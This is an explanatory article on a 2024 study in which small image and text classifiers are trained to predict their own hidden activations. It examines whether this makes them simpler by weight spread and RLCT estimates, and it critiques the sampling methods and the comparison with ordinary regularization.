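# Self-Modeling as an Auxiliary Task: Does Predicting Its Own Activations Make a Neural Network Simpler?

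## What it means for a network to model itself

In machine learning, self-modeling means training a neural network to predict some of its own internal activity while it also learns its main task. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict numbers the networks computed internally while classifying. These networks were simpler by two measures than networks trained only to classify, and in most cases they lost little accuracy. The researchers argue that such networks should also be easier for others to predict and better at cooperating, but they did not test either idea.

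### Layers, weights, activations and losses

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest network in the study classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of gray images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The input is a list of 784 brightness values, one per pixel. The output is a list of ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. A hidden layer sits between the input and the output. A layer is a group of units that do their arithmetic at the same stage, and "hidden" means only that the results are neither the input nor the final output.

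Each hidden unit multiplies each of the 784 inputs by a separate number, called a weight, then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum (a common choice turns negative sums into zero). The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each image. The smallest hidden layer in the study has 64 units, so it produces 64 activations per image, using about 50,000 weights.

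Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For classification, the study used cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. After each batch of 64 examples, a procedure called an optimizer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step many thousands of times produces a classifier. The procedure doesn't specify what the hidden activations should be, so they take whatever values help lower the loss.

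An auxiliary task is a second task that a network trains on at the same time as its main one, with its own loss. The optimizer lowers the sum of the two losses, so any weights the tasks share have to work for both. Premakumar and colleagues trace the technique to Caruana's 1997 work on multitask learning. They also mention the 2015 Inception image classifier, whose designers attached extra classification outputs partway through the network to keep the training signal from fading in the early layers. The correct answers for such tasks normally come with the data as labels, but in self-modeling they are the network's own activations.

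### The self-modeling task

The researchers choose a target layer and enlarge the final layer so that it outputs the class scores plus a prediction of each target-layer unit's activation. An MNIST network with 64 hidden units then has 74 outputs: ten scores and 64 predictions. Here a denotes the list of actual activations and â ("a-hat") the list of predictions. Both lists come from the same image and the same run through the network, so "predict" here means estimating what an earlier layer has just computed.

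The total loss is

L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) |â − a|²

where L_c is the classification loss, n is the number of activations to predict, and |â − a|² is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the activations. The researchers fix w_c and w_s before training to set how much each task counts. These two are settings of the training procedure and have nothing to do with the weights inside the network. The setting for the self-modeling task is the auxiliary weight (AW).

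Suppose a target layer has three units whose activations for some image are a = (2.0, 0.5, 1.5), while the final layer outputs â = (1.0, 0.5, 2.0). The differences are −1.0, 0 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 1.25, and dividing by three gives a self-modeling loss of 0.417. If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct digit, L_c is 0.223. With w_c and w_s both at 1, the total loss is 0.640. With w_s at 10 instead, the total is 4.39, about 95 percent of which comes from the self-modeling task.

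Moving the predictions halfway toward the activations, to (1.5, 0.5, 1.75), cuts the self-modeling error from 0.417 to 0.104. Moving the activations halfway toward the predictions instead brings them to the same values and gives the same error. Premakumar and colleagues point out that both â and a depend on the network's weights, and that the optimizer has no built-in bias toward adjusting the weights behind one or the other. Improving â is what people ordinarily mean by learning a model of something, whereas changing a alters the thing being modeled.

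In a real network the two changes happen together. The hidden activations feed the final layer, so any shift in a also shifts â and the class scores. The classification loss limits how far the activations can drift, because L_c would rise if they became trivially easy to predict but no longer separated a 3 from an 8. If a researcher instead trains a separate program to predict the activations of a finished network, only the predictions can improve, because the network's weights are fixed.

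In the MNIST set-up, the final layer receives as input the same activations it has to predict. It could therefore do the task by copying them to the output, which is called the identity solution. The self-modeling loss would then be zero and would put no pressure on the hidden layer to change. Much of the later argument about the study depends on how close the trained networks come to this solution.

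### Other things that go by the same name

Roboticists had already used the term "self-modeling" in a different sense. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics. They let simulated robots move at random, trained a model on the recordings to predict the robot's next physical state from its current state and motor commands, and then trained a controller entirely on the model's output. The more joints a robot had, the more this helped compared with learning directly from the same amount of data. Such a model actually forecasts future states, and it is used for planning. Its target is also fixed, since learning to predict how a robot's legs move does not make them easier to predict, whereas a network that learns to predict its own activations can make them more predictable.

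Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, distinguishes robot body models from networks that predict their internal states, and adds a third kind of self-model. In the third, the system disables its own components one or two at a time, records how this impairs its function, and learns to predict the effect of removals it has not yet tried. In the work of Premakumar and colleagues, the network predicts only its activity during normal operation, with no components disabled.

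The "self-model" in this study is a list of numbers that a network produces to predict its own activations, and training compares each number with the actual activation. This differs from a language model's written description of its reasoning or confidence, which may or may not correspond to what happened inside the model. The networks in this study produce no text. Even the one that takes movie reviews as input answers with a classification of the review's sentiment.

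The task does not require self-awareness either. If the researchers replaced the targets with the activations of a second network of the same size, looking at the same image, the final layer would still have to output 64 numbers close to 64 other numbers. Nothing in the network would mark the new targets as another network's. The training would change, though, because the optimizer could no longer lower the loss by altering the targets. The word "self" means that the targets come from the network being trained, so training can change them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the learning advantage of a separate self-model may have contributed to the origin of self-awareness in humans, but that is a conjecture about evolution. Tomaszewski is more careful, using "self-knowledge" only "in a strictly predictive and operational sense" and warning against reading consciousness or introspection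 into it, a caution that also applies to a digit classifier.

### Where the idea came from

An interest in consciousness is nonetheless part of the study's history. Its senior author is Michael Graziano, a professor of psychology and neuroscience at Princeton, whose laboratory, according to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, investigates how information-processing systems conclude that they have subjective experience. Psychologists have long held that the brain keeps a body schema, a rough model of the body's shape and position. In his attention schema theory, Graziano proposes that the brain keeps a similar model of its own attention, the process by which it favors some signals over others. On this theory, the model helps the brain control attention but is simplified and leaves out the neural mechanics, and people who say that they have an inner awareness are reporting the model's contents.

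The theory also applies to social behavior. Premakumar and colleagues cite evidence that modeling one's own attention and modeling other people's attention use overlapping brain systems, so learning one may help with the other. They also cite experiments in which artificial agents with an attention schema did better, especially on cooperative tasks. Nobody had explained why a self-model should help, and their 2024 study was meant to supply a mechanism.

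None of the networks in the study has an attention mechanism, so none could have the attention schema that Graziano's theory describes. They predict their own activations instead. The study therefore tests the more general idea that a self-model of any kind changes the system that has it, and a positive result would not show that Graziano is right about consciousness.

The other source was AE Studio, a company of programmers, designers and data scientists. It says it uses its consulting profits to fund research that it considers promising but overlooked. It began with brain-computer interfaces. In December 2023, *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023) described the company's turn to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The company reasons that there are many possible solutions and that researchers have explored few of them. Attention schema theory fitted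 its search for overlooked approaches. AE Studio took up the collaboration with Graziano because it suspects that consciousness may be an essential part of what makes humans prosocial (disposed to help and cooperate).

This motive raises a worry, because if attention schema theory is correct, building self-models into AI systems might be a step toward conscious ones, which could have moral claims. The worry is remote for networks of the size used here, but the researchers acknowledge it in *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, their later post about the study. They say they discussed it at length before pursuing the work and concluded that studying consciousness deliberately in small models is better than letting it emerge unpredictably in large ones.

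Five of the study's seven authors worked at AE Studio: Vickram Premakumar, Michael Vaiana, Florin Pop, Judd Rosenblatt and Diogo Schwerz de Lucena. Kirsten Ziman and Graziano were at Princeton. AE Studio, which hoped self-modeling would prove useful for alignment, also funded the research through a grant. Such involvement is common in the field and is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes replication by outsiders more valuable. The paper offers its code only on request.

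The paper appeared on arXiv in July 2024. The post followed later that year on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, with an appendix that answers questions from early readers. In 2026 *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published the paper (volume 384, issue 2320, article 20240531) in a theme issue on world models, the internal models that animals and machines use to represent their surroundings and predict what will happen. In their introduction, Safron, Levin and Klimaj include self-referential models among the kinds the issue covers.

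### The hypothesis

Premakumar and colleagues propose that a network given the self-modeling task will use its freedom to change its activations. In their words, part of "learning to self-model is learning to make oneself modelable". They expect this to make the network simpler, so they class self-modeling as a form of regularization, meaning any pressure in training that favors simpler solutions. A follow-up from November 2024, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, makes the same point: "learning a self-model restructures the self". It also describes another way a self-model could help an agent interact with others, which is that an agent that has learned to predict its own attention might transfer the skill to predicting theirs. Transfer would make the agent better at predicting others, while restructuring would make it easier for others to predict.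 Premakumar and colleagues study only restructuring.

Training can lower the self-modeling loss by changing the activations a as well as the predictions â, so it could restructure the network. The loss formula does not establish that this happens, much less that a network with more predictable activations is simpler. Suppose that every activation in the hidden layer shrank to a tenth of its size, while the weights from that layer to the class scores grew tenfold. If the predictions shrank in step with the activations, their squared errors would be a hundred times smaller. But the class scores would not change, and the network would compute the same function with the same number of working parts. A low self-modeling loss is therefore weak evidence of simplicity, and the hypothesis has to be tested with a measure of complexity that does not depend on how well the network predicts itself.

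## How complexity was measured and what the experiments found

Premakumar and colleagues used two measures of complexity. The first, weight spread, is the standard deviation of the weights in the network's final layer. Researchers can compute it exactly, but it is a poor guide to complexity. The second, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), measures roughly how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. Parameters are the numbers that training can adjust, and nearly all of them are weights. The RLCT is a better guide in theory, but for networks like these researchers can only estimate it, and the estimate depends heavily on the method they use.

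### Weight spread

A final layer with the four weights 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.4 has a weight spread of 0.316. *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* argues that a narrower spread suggests more weights close to zero and so a sparser network. Common regularization methods also push weights toward zero.

Weight spread is an imperfect measure of complexity because it can change without changing what the network computes. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 3 through a weight of 2. Its activation is 6, and an outgoing weight of 0.5 passes on 3. Halving the incoming weight lowers the activation to 3, and doubling the outgoing weight to 1 still passes on 3. If every hidden unit is rescaled this way, the class scores stay the same for every image, but the spread of the four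 weights above doubles to 0.632.

The tenfold rescaling described earlier works the same way, so it would raise the weight spread while lowering the self-modeling loss.

A narrow spread does not guarantee sparsity either. If the weights are split evenly between 0.5 and −0.5, the spread is 0.5 and no weight is zero. If half the weights are zero and the rest are split evenly between 1 and −1, the spread is wider, at 0.71, even though this set of weights is sparser.

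### The real log canonical threshold

The RLCT comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version for a single trained network. Start from weights w* at a minimum of the loss, and collect all nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a small tolerance ε. Their volume V(ε) shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, approximately as

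V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the RLCT. (At some minima the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which does not alter λ.)

Suppose a model has only two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the RLCT is 1. If the loss is only w₁², w₂ can take any value, so the low-loss settings fill a strip of width 2√ε and the RLCT is 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10.

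In these two cases, each weight that affects the loss adds 1/2 to the RLCT. This rule doesn't hold for w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, which has an RLCT of 1/4 because the loss is zero along both axes and very low around them. The RLCT is at most half the number of parameters, so its maximum is about 25,000 for the MNIST network with 64 hidden units. Trained networks usually have a lower RLCT than the maximum because many changes to their weights don't affect the output.

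Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of the weights' coordinates that preserves the loss also preserves the RLCT. One such change is halving the weights into a layer and doubling the weights out of it.

The RLCT measures simplicity only relative to a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that can implement either the identity function or a random lookup table. The lookup table has an RLCT of 1/16 and the identity function 1/2, so the lookup table is simpler by this measure. They call the example contrived and think the RLCT may reflect simplicity in a broader sense in real neural networks, but they have not shown that it does.

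### Estimating the RLCT by sampling

Nobody can calculate the RLCT of an ordinary trained network exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by nudging the weights and watching how much the loss rises. Their method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at w* and takes thousands of small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss, some random noise and a pull back toward w*, whose strength researchers call the localization, γ. The estimate is

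λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, n / log n is about 5,450, so a rise of 0.02 in the average loss gives an estimate of 109. If many changes to the weights are harmless, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers and whose true values are known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true values are unknown for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, so the team compared only estimates made with the same sampling settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which many researchers regard as mild forms of regularization, gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

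Later work has found plain SGLD less dependable than some of its variants. In *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers, two versions that adapt the step size to each weight ranked networks correctly over a wider range of settings than plain SGLD. On a small language model, one of these versions gave consistent estimates throughout training, while plain SGLD did not. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also reports better results from an adaptive version on deep linear networks. Estimates also depend on γ. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the estimate for a single trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. An RLCT estimate therefore means little on its own, and comparisons need identical settings. Premakumar and colleagues used plain SGLD, the usual choice in 2024.

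### The three experiments

The researchers trained each network ten times from different random starting points and plotted the averages with 95 percent confidence intervals. Most results appear only in plots, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

The MNIST networks had a single hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, with auxiliary weights (AW) from 1 to 50. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The network for it was ResNet-18 with an extra hidden layer of 2,000 units before the output, and AW ranged from 0.5 to 2. Training also included random rotation, shifting and mirroring of the photographs, which is itself a form of regularization, and the effect of self-modeling persisted.

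The third task was to classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. The network stores 64 learned numbers for each of about 100,000 words (a word embedding), combines the numbers for the words in a review, and passes the result through a hidden layer of 128 units. AW was 100 or 500. These values can't be compared directly with those for the image networks, because the same AW has more effect when activations are larger.

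| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight spread, compared with baseline | Lower, and falling as AW rose | Lower, but with no steady fall as AW rose | Lower, and lowest at AW 500 |
| RLCT, compared with baseline | Lower, with anomalies in small networks at high AW | Lower, and falling as AW rose | Lower, and lowest at AW 500 |
| Test accuracy | No gain, and a collapse in small networks at high AW | No gain | Slightly higher, especially at AW 500 |

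The study's main result is that self-modeling lowered both measures on all three tasks. The fall in weight spread also shows that the networks did not merely shrink their activations and enlarge the outgoing weights to compensate, since that would have increased the weight spread.

The IMDB result is perhaps the most encouraging, because accuracy rose slightly while both complexity measures fell. The network therefore didn't become simpler by getting worse at the task, which is always possible. The researchers had not predicted the gain in accuracy, and they suggest that reduced complexity may partly explain it.

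### Results that do not fit

On MNIST, accuracy collapsed in the networks with 64 and 128 hidden units when AW was 20 or 50, and their RLCT values were outliers. The self-modeling task had presumably displaced classification. These cases should not count as evidence for the hypothesis, because a network that can no longer tell digits apart may be simple but does not solve the same problem. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* that complexity falls as AW rises "without significantly affecting task performance".

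RLCT generally fell as AW rose, while weight spread did so on MNIST and IMDB but not on CIFAR-10. These results support a weaker claim than the one in a summary on AE Studio's website, where Premakumar and colleagues write that the complexity measures "decrease proportionally" as AW rises and call this a dose-response relationship. The IMDB experiments used only two AW values, too few to show whether the decline was proportional.

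The 2024 paper does not report how accurately the networks predicted their own activations. The hypothesis is that a network becomes simpler in order to predict itself better, so a test of it would check whether self-prediction improves as complexity falls. The later post discusses only whether the networks learned to copy their activations, and gives no error figures.

The reporting also has smaller inconsistencies. The researchers measured the IMDB networks' accuracy at the end of training, after 500 epochs (passes through the training data), but estimated the RLCT at epoch 250. For CIFAR-10, the appendix text gives γ as 1,000, but a figure caption gives 100.

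The sampling is a larger concern. Lau and colleagues recommend choosing a step size that keeps the acceptance rate, a diagnostic of numerical error in the sampler's steps, between 0.9 and 0.95. Premakumar and colleagues expected rates near 1 but found relatively low ones. They suspect this happened because they kept the step size constant during sampling, so they treat the rate as a weak indicator. They chose their settings by looking for loss curves that rose smoothly to a plateau, which is reasonable but depends on judgment. Steps that are too large tend to inflate the complexity estimate, which could exaggerate the difference between networks if the inflation were worse in the baseline.

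Lau and colleagues also advise keeping γ between 1 and 10, because a stronger pull can outweigh the loss. The experiments set γ to 10 for IMDB but 1,000 for MNIST. A model with a single weight w illustrates the effect. Its loss is (h/2)w², where h sets how steeply the loss rises, and its true RLCT is 1/2 for any positive h. With 60,000 examples and h at 0.1, the estimator gives about 0.49 when γ is 10 and 0.18 when γ is 1,000. With h at 0.025, the estimates fall to about 0.47 and 0.06.

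Halving a network's final-layer weights would reduce h by about this much for the weights that feed the hidden layer. So with a strong pull, a narrower weight spread could lower the estimated RLCT even if the true RLCT stayed the same. This is an inference from the formula, and it is unknown how far it applies to the real networks. But it weakens the claim on AE Studio's website that the two measures are "independent", at least for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

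### Whether the sampling started from a minimum

The definition of the RLCT assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss. The researchers trained the self-modeling networks on the joint loss but estimated the RLCT on the classification loss alone, and weights that minimize the sum of two losses do not necessarily minimize either one. The researchers had a good reason to leave out the self-modeling loss, since the extra outputs would have added parameters that the baseline network lacks.

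If they don't, the sampler can move downhill from its starting point. The average loss then rises less than it should, or even falls, and the estimate comes out too low. Lau and colleagues warn that it can become negative. What follows is an inference from the method, not a published finding.

In an example with a single weight w, the classification loss is w² and the self-modeling loss is (w − 0.01)². The joint loss is lowest at w = 0.01 × AW/(1 + AW), which moves away from zero as AW rises. With 60,000 examples and a weak pull toward the starting point, the estimated RLCT is 0.50 for the baseline, 0.36 at AW 1, 0.26 at AW 2, 0.05 at AW 10 and slightly negative at AW 50. The classification loss never changes and its true RLCT is always 1/2, so the apparent decline in complexity comes entirely from starting the sampler at the joint minimum instead of at w = 0, where the classification loss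 is lowest.

The error in the estimate can be large even when accuracy hardly changes. At AW 10 in this example, the classification loss is less than 0.0001 above its minimum. In a full MNIST network, if the loss were 0.01 above its minimum and the sampler removed that excess, the estimate would fall by about 55.

Some evidence suggests that the problem occurred. The researchers explain in their appendix that a falling loss during sampling shows that training had not reached a minimum, and they mention this "especially in the cases of our over-weighted self-modeling variants". They also report that the networks did not settle on the identity solution, which would have removed any conflict between the two tasks.

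Other considerations make the doubt less serious. The high γ on MNIST pulls the sampler strongly toward its starting point, which would have limited its drift in directions where the loss is fairly flat. The baseline networks may not have been at a minimum either, because once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can usually keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a penalty on large weights, they too left the penalty out of the loss used for sampling, and their estimates were lower when the penalty was stronger. But their result is open to the same question, because nobody knows the true values for that network.

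The doubt is most serious for MNIST at high AW, where the two tasks plainly conflicted. A steady fall in estimated RLCT with rising AW is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bias would produce the same pattern. This is no reason to think that the whole effect is an artifact.

### Replication

No independent group appears to have repeated the measurements. To do so, a group would have to request the code or write its own. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* describes the result as background to experiments on agents that model attention.

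Tomaszewski also cites the result, but in his own experiments he disabled a network's components. In a small artificial system whose structure was known in advance, raising the number of paired removals from 4 to 56 cut the error on untried removals from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When he shuffled the record of which removal had caused which effect, as a control, the error rose about fivefold. He did not test whether learning to predict activations lowers weight spread or RLCT, so his results neither confirm nor undermine the 2024 findings. He did measure the quality of the self-model directly, which the 2024 paper does not.

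## Whether self-prediction differs from ordinary regularization

The fall in complexity, if real, may come from an ordinary regularizing effect rather than from networks learning to make themselves predictable. Two standard methods simplify networks without a self-model: weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and activation regularization, which penalizes large activations. If the self-modeling task works mainly by shrinking activations, penalizing their size directly should have the same effect with less computation.

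### What the loss does to weights and activations

Suppose the final layer computes its predictions as â = Wa, where W is the square matrix of weights that turns n activations into n predictions. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so W = I is the identity solution. If E stands for W − I, the prediction error â − a equals Ea, and the self-modeling loss is

L_s = (1/n) |Ea|²

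Training lowers a loss by moving against its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number increases. Here there are two gradients to consider:

- on the prediction weights W: (2/n) E a aᵀ
- on the activations a: (2/n) EᵀE a

Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped, and a aᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of activations. The average of this table over many inputs shows which activations tend to be large together. In the joint loss, AW multiplies both gradients.

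The appendix to *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* derives the self-modeling gradient on W and compares it with that of weight decay. A weight-decay penalty of λ|W|² has gradient 2λW, so it pulls every weight toward zero in proportion to its size, regardless of the data. The self-modeling gradient contains the activations and pulls W toward I. The post concludes that self-modeling is "qualitatively different" because it adapts to the input data.

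The comparison is correct, but it concerns W, which Premakumar and colleagues removed along with the prediction outputs before measuring complexity. The self-modeling task can therefore affect the measurements only by changing the activations, and so the rest of the network. That effect depends on the gradient with respect to a, which the post does not derive.

Activation regularization with the penalty (1/n)|a|² has the gradient (2/n)a, which differs from the self-modeling gradient only by the factor EᵀE. The table below compares the two methods for two activations, a = (2, 1). Its last two columns give the gradient on a, which here pulls the activations toward zero.

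| Prediction weights | Self-modeling loss | Pull from self-modeling | Pull from activation regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0 | 2.5 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| W = 0.5I | 0.625 | (0.5, 0.25) | (2, 1) |
| W = I | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

At W = 0, the network predicts zero for every activation, and self-modeling is identical to activation regularization. Its pull is a quarter as strong halfway to the identity solution and disappears at the identity solution. Networks usually start training with small random weights, so self-modeling starts out close to activation regularization, and its effect weakens as the predictions improve.

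### The comparison that a reader asked for

A reader commenting on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* described the case in the table's first row, where the network always predicts that its activations are zero and training then makes them very small. The reader called this "a roundabout way to implement" activation regularization, with no real self-modeling involved, and asked whether penalizing activations directly would give similar results for weight spread and RLCT.

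Berg, who replied for AE Studio, agreed that the loss resembles activation regularization but argued that the dynamics are more complex because W and the activations change together. Berg added that the gradient depends on the full covariance of the activations (the a aᵀ table) and is "not just pushing them toward zero or any fixed vector".

The point about covariance does not distinguish self-modeling from activation regularization. Suppose the hidden layer is linear, so that a = Vx for an input x and a weight matrix V. The gradient with respect to V is then (2/n) V x xᵀ for activation regularization and (2/n) EᵀE V x xᵀ for self-modeling. Both depend on the data through x xᵀ. The commenter had already noted that activation regularization adapts to the data. Even weight decay can do so. *OUIDecay* (2026) describes a method that uses activation patterns to adjust the strength of weight decay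 in each layer during training. Of the two gradients, only the one for self-modeling has the factor EᵀE, which changes as the network gets better at predicting itself. Berg's remark that W and the activations change together is therefore the stronger part of the reply, but it doesn't show that the extra complexity makes networks simpler.

The commenter also wondered whether it would matter if the network guessed a fixed list of numbers instead of zeros. It would, because the loss would then penalize variance instead of size. If the final layer adds a learned constant to each prediction and W stays at zero, the best constant is the activation's average over the data, and the remaining loss is the activation's variance. An activation that is 9 for one image and 11 for another has an average square of 101 but a variance of only 1. A constant guess therefore pulls activations toward their average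 without penalizing their size, so a fair comparison needs a penalty on variance as well as one on size.

Berg called the comparison "a great idea" and promised to report back. The AE Studio website's summary of the study by Premakumar and colleagues includes no results from such a comparison.

In the same reply, Berg says the team had not added batch normalization or other forms of regularization. This isn't quite true for CIFAR-10, because the random changes to the photographs were a form of regularization. The standard ResNet-18 design also includes batch normalization, which rescales a unit's values to a standard average and spread across each batch. The paper describes adding a hidden layer to that design and doesn't mention removing anything, so Berg may have meant only that the team added no further regularization.

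Batch normalization cancels any overall shrinking of the weights just before it, which makes small activations harder to produce. But the extra hidden layer comes after the last batch normalization step, so its activations could still shrink.

The listed settings for MNIST and IMDB include no regularization, not even weight decay, so the baseline was easy to improve on. Many ordinary penalties might have lowered both measures.

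### Does the network copy its activations?

The post reports that W moves toward the identity matrix during training but W − I "does not approach zero". It concludes from this that the network balances self-prediction against classification and avoids the trivial solution.

A comment on the post questioned why the network would have to balance classification against self-prediction. The final layer has separate weights for the class scores and the predictions. In an MNIST network with 64 hidden units, 640 weights produce the scores and another 4,096 produce the predictions. The prediction weights could become an identity matrix without changing the weights for the scores. Berg answered that training finds local optima, not the global one, and that the classification loss and the covariance of the activations together create a landscape where local optima dominate.

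The formulas do not support this when a linear final layer reads the same layer it has to predict, as in the MNIST set-up. The following argument is based on those formulas and is not a published result. The classification loss doesn't depend on W, so training can settle only where the self-modeling gradient on W averages zero over the data, which means the average of E a aᵀ is zero. Multiplying this average by Eᵀ and summing the diagonal gives the average of |Ea|², the squared prediction error, so that must be zero too. (A learned constant in the predictions doesn't change the conclusion.) There is therefore no local optimum with imperfect predictions.

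W can also copy the activations perfectly without being the identity matrix, because Ea has to be zero only for activations that occur. For example, with a = (2, 1) again and held fixed, one gradient descent step of size 0.2 from W = 0 gives a W with the rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). Its predictions are 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2 and 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, which are exactly right. Yet the size of W − I (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) has fallen only from 1.41 to 1. Both gradients are now zero, so W will get no closer to I.

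A real network receives many different inputs, which rules out most, but not all, such shortcuts. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every image, the weights from that unit to the predictions get no gradient and keep their random starting values. W − I then never reaches zero, no matter how well the network copies its activations.

Small activations have a similar effect. The gradient on W contains the activations twice, so shrinking them tenfold slows its learning a hundredfold. A single activation a with a single prediction weight w shows where this can lead. Ignore classification, start at w = 0, and let training adjust both numbers in very small steps at the same rate. Then (1 − w)² and a² fall by equal amounts until one of them reaches zero:

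- Starting from a = 2, w reaches 1 and a falls only to about 1.73, so the network learns to copy.
- Starting from a = 0.5, a shrinks to zero while w gets no further than about 0.13.

In the second case, w stays far from 1 because the activation has vanished, as in the first commenter's scenario. In a full network, the classification loss would counteract this, since computing the class scores requires some activations. But a nonzero W − I could come from copying, shrinkage or unfinished training, and we can't tell which from the post's observation. The self-prediction error relative to the variance of the activations would be more informative.

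If training did settle in the MNIST set-up, the self-modeling loss would no longer pull on the weights by the end. Weight decay and activation regularization keep pulling, so they change where training settles. Self-modeling could still have a lasting effect, because many settings of the weights classify the training images equally well and an early pull might steer the network toward a simpler one. But that would differ from the continuing balance between two tasks that the post describes.

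The argument that self-prediction is more than a fading penalty is stronger when the network has to predict a layer that its final layer cannot read. The prediction error may then never reach zero, so the pressure on the activations can last. On CIFAR-10, the targets included both the extra hidden layer and the input to that layer. The final layer could copy the hidden layer's activations but had to reconstruct the input from them. The post also reports that the benefits persisted when the targets were earlier layers, though it gives no figures.

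Other researchers have designed methods that prevent copying. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a paper about a new regularization method, describes a technique from 2019 in which a small auxiliary model learns to reconstruct a hidden layer of a larger network. The reconstruction error also trains the larger network, which pushes it toward activations that the small model can capture. A 2020 version uses a linear auxiliary model. A 2026 penalty by Kazanskii pushes each hidden layer's activations toward a low-dimensional linear subspace, so that a few underlying numbers can account for most of them. Like self-modeling, these methods rely on the network's freedom to change the activations being predicted. But here the pressure comes from the predictor's limits, whether or not the predictor counts as part of the network.

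### Spare capacity and simpler predictions

A later commenter on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* offered a different explanation. Even the smallest network had high accuracy on MNIST, which suggests that all of the networks had more capacity than they needed. The self-modeling task may use up the excess, leaving less room for overfitting (learning accidental details of the training examples). If so, the largest AW that preserves accuracy should fall toward zero as the problem gets harder relative to the size of the network.

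The collapse of the small MNIST networks at high AW fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The loss formula divides AW by the number of activations, so at the same AW the penalty weight per activation is eight times as large in a 64-unit layer as in a 512-unit layer (0.78 versus 0.10 at AW 50). The small networks therefore faced a stronger penalty on each activation, in addition to having less capacity. The stronger penalty can't fully explain the collapse, because the 256-unit network kept its accuracy at AW 50 (0.20 per activation) while the 128-unit network lost it at AW 20 (0.16).

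The explanation that self-modeling is demanding also fits the MNIST set-up poorly. The commenter assumed that perfect self-prediction is possible only in trivial cases, but this set-up is one of them. The final layer has its own weights for the predictions, so it can copy the activations without extra work from the hidden layer. The explanation is more plausible for targets that the final layer can't read directly. It would also apply to any demanding second task, with or without a self-model.

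The same commenter suggested training the network to predict less, such as the sign of each activation, the range of the activations or their average. On this view, predicting every activation reproduces the activations in full instead of summarizing them.

In the simpler of the two designs in *Gaussian Neural Networks* (Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß, 2026), each hidden unit has a learned average and an estimate of how far its activation normally varies. The added loss penalizes departures from the average, more heavily when the estimated variation is small. This is close to the constant guess discussed above, with an adjustable tolerance.

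They trained networks with three hidden layers on ten datasets and, unlike Premakumar and colleagues, compared the results with those from weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The simpler design beat an unregularized network on nine datasets and tied with it on the tenth.

The gains were clearest in predicting quantities. For example, the average error in guessing a song's year of release fell from 7.0 years to 6.2, while weight decay made almost no difference. The gains in classification were tiny. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10, the new design reached 27.8 percent accuracy, the same as weight decay, compared with 27.6 percent for the plain network. On handwritten digits, dropout did better than the new design.

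Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß show that a penalty on unexpected activations can help without a detailed self-model, but they did not measure weight spread or RLCT, so their results don't show whether the networks became simpler. They also found it inadvisable to simply add the two losses, because training could then focus almost entirely on the network's own activations. Instead, they continually rescaled the added loss to keep it at a chosen fraction of the main one. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapsed when they set the fraction at one half or more, much as it did in the small MNIST networks at high AW.

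### When predictability is a fault

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, researchers often treat the pressure toward easily predicted activations as a problem. An agent may learn numerical features that describe each state of its surroundings, and learn to predict the next state's features from the current state's. Because the features are learned, the agent can lower its prediction error by making them less varied. In the extreme case, called representation collapse, every state gets the same features, which makes the prediction perfect but the features useless.

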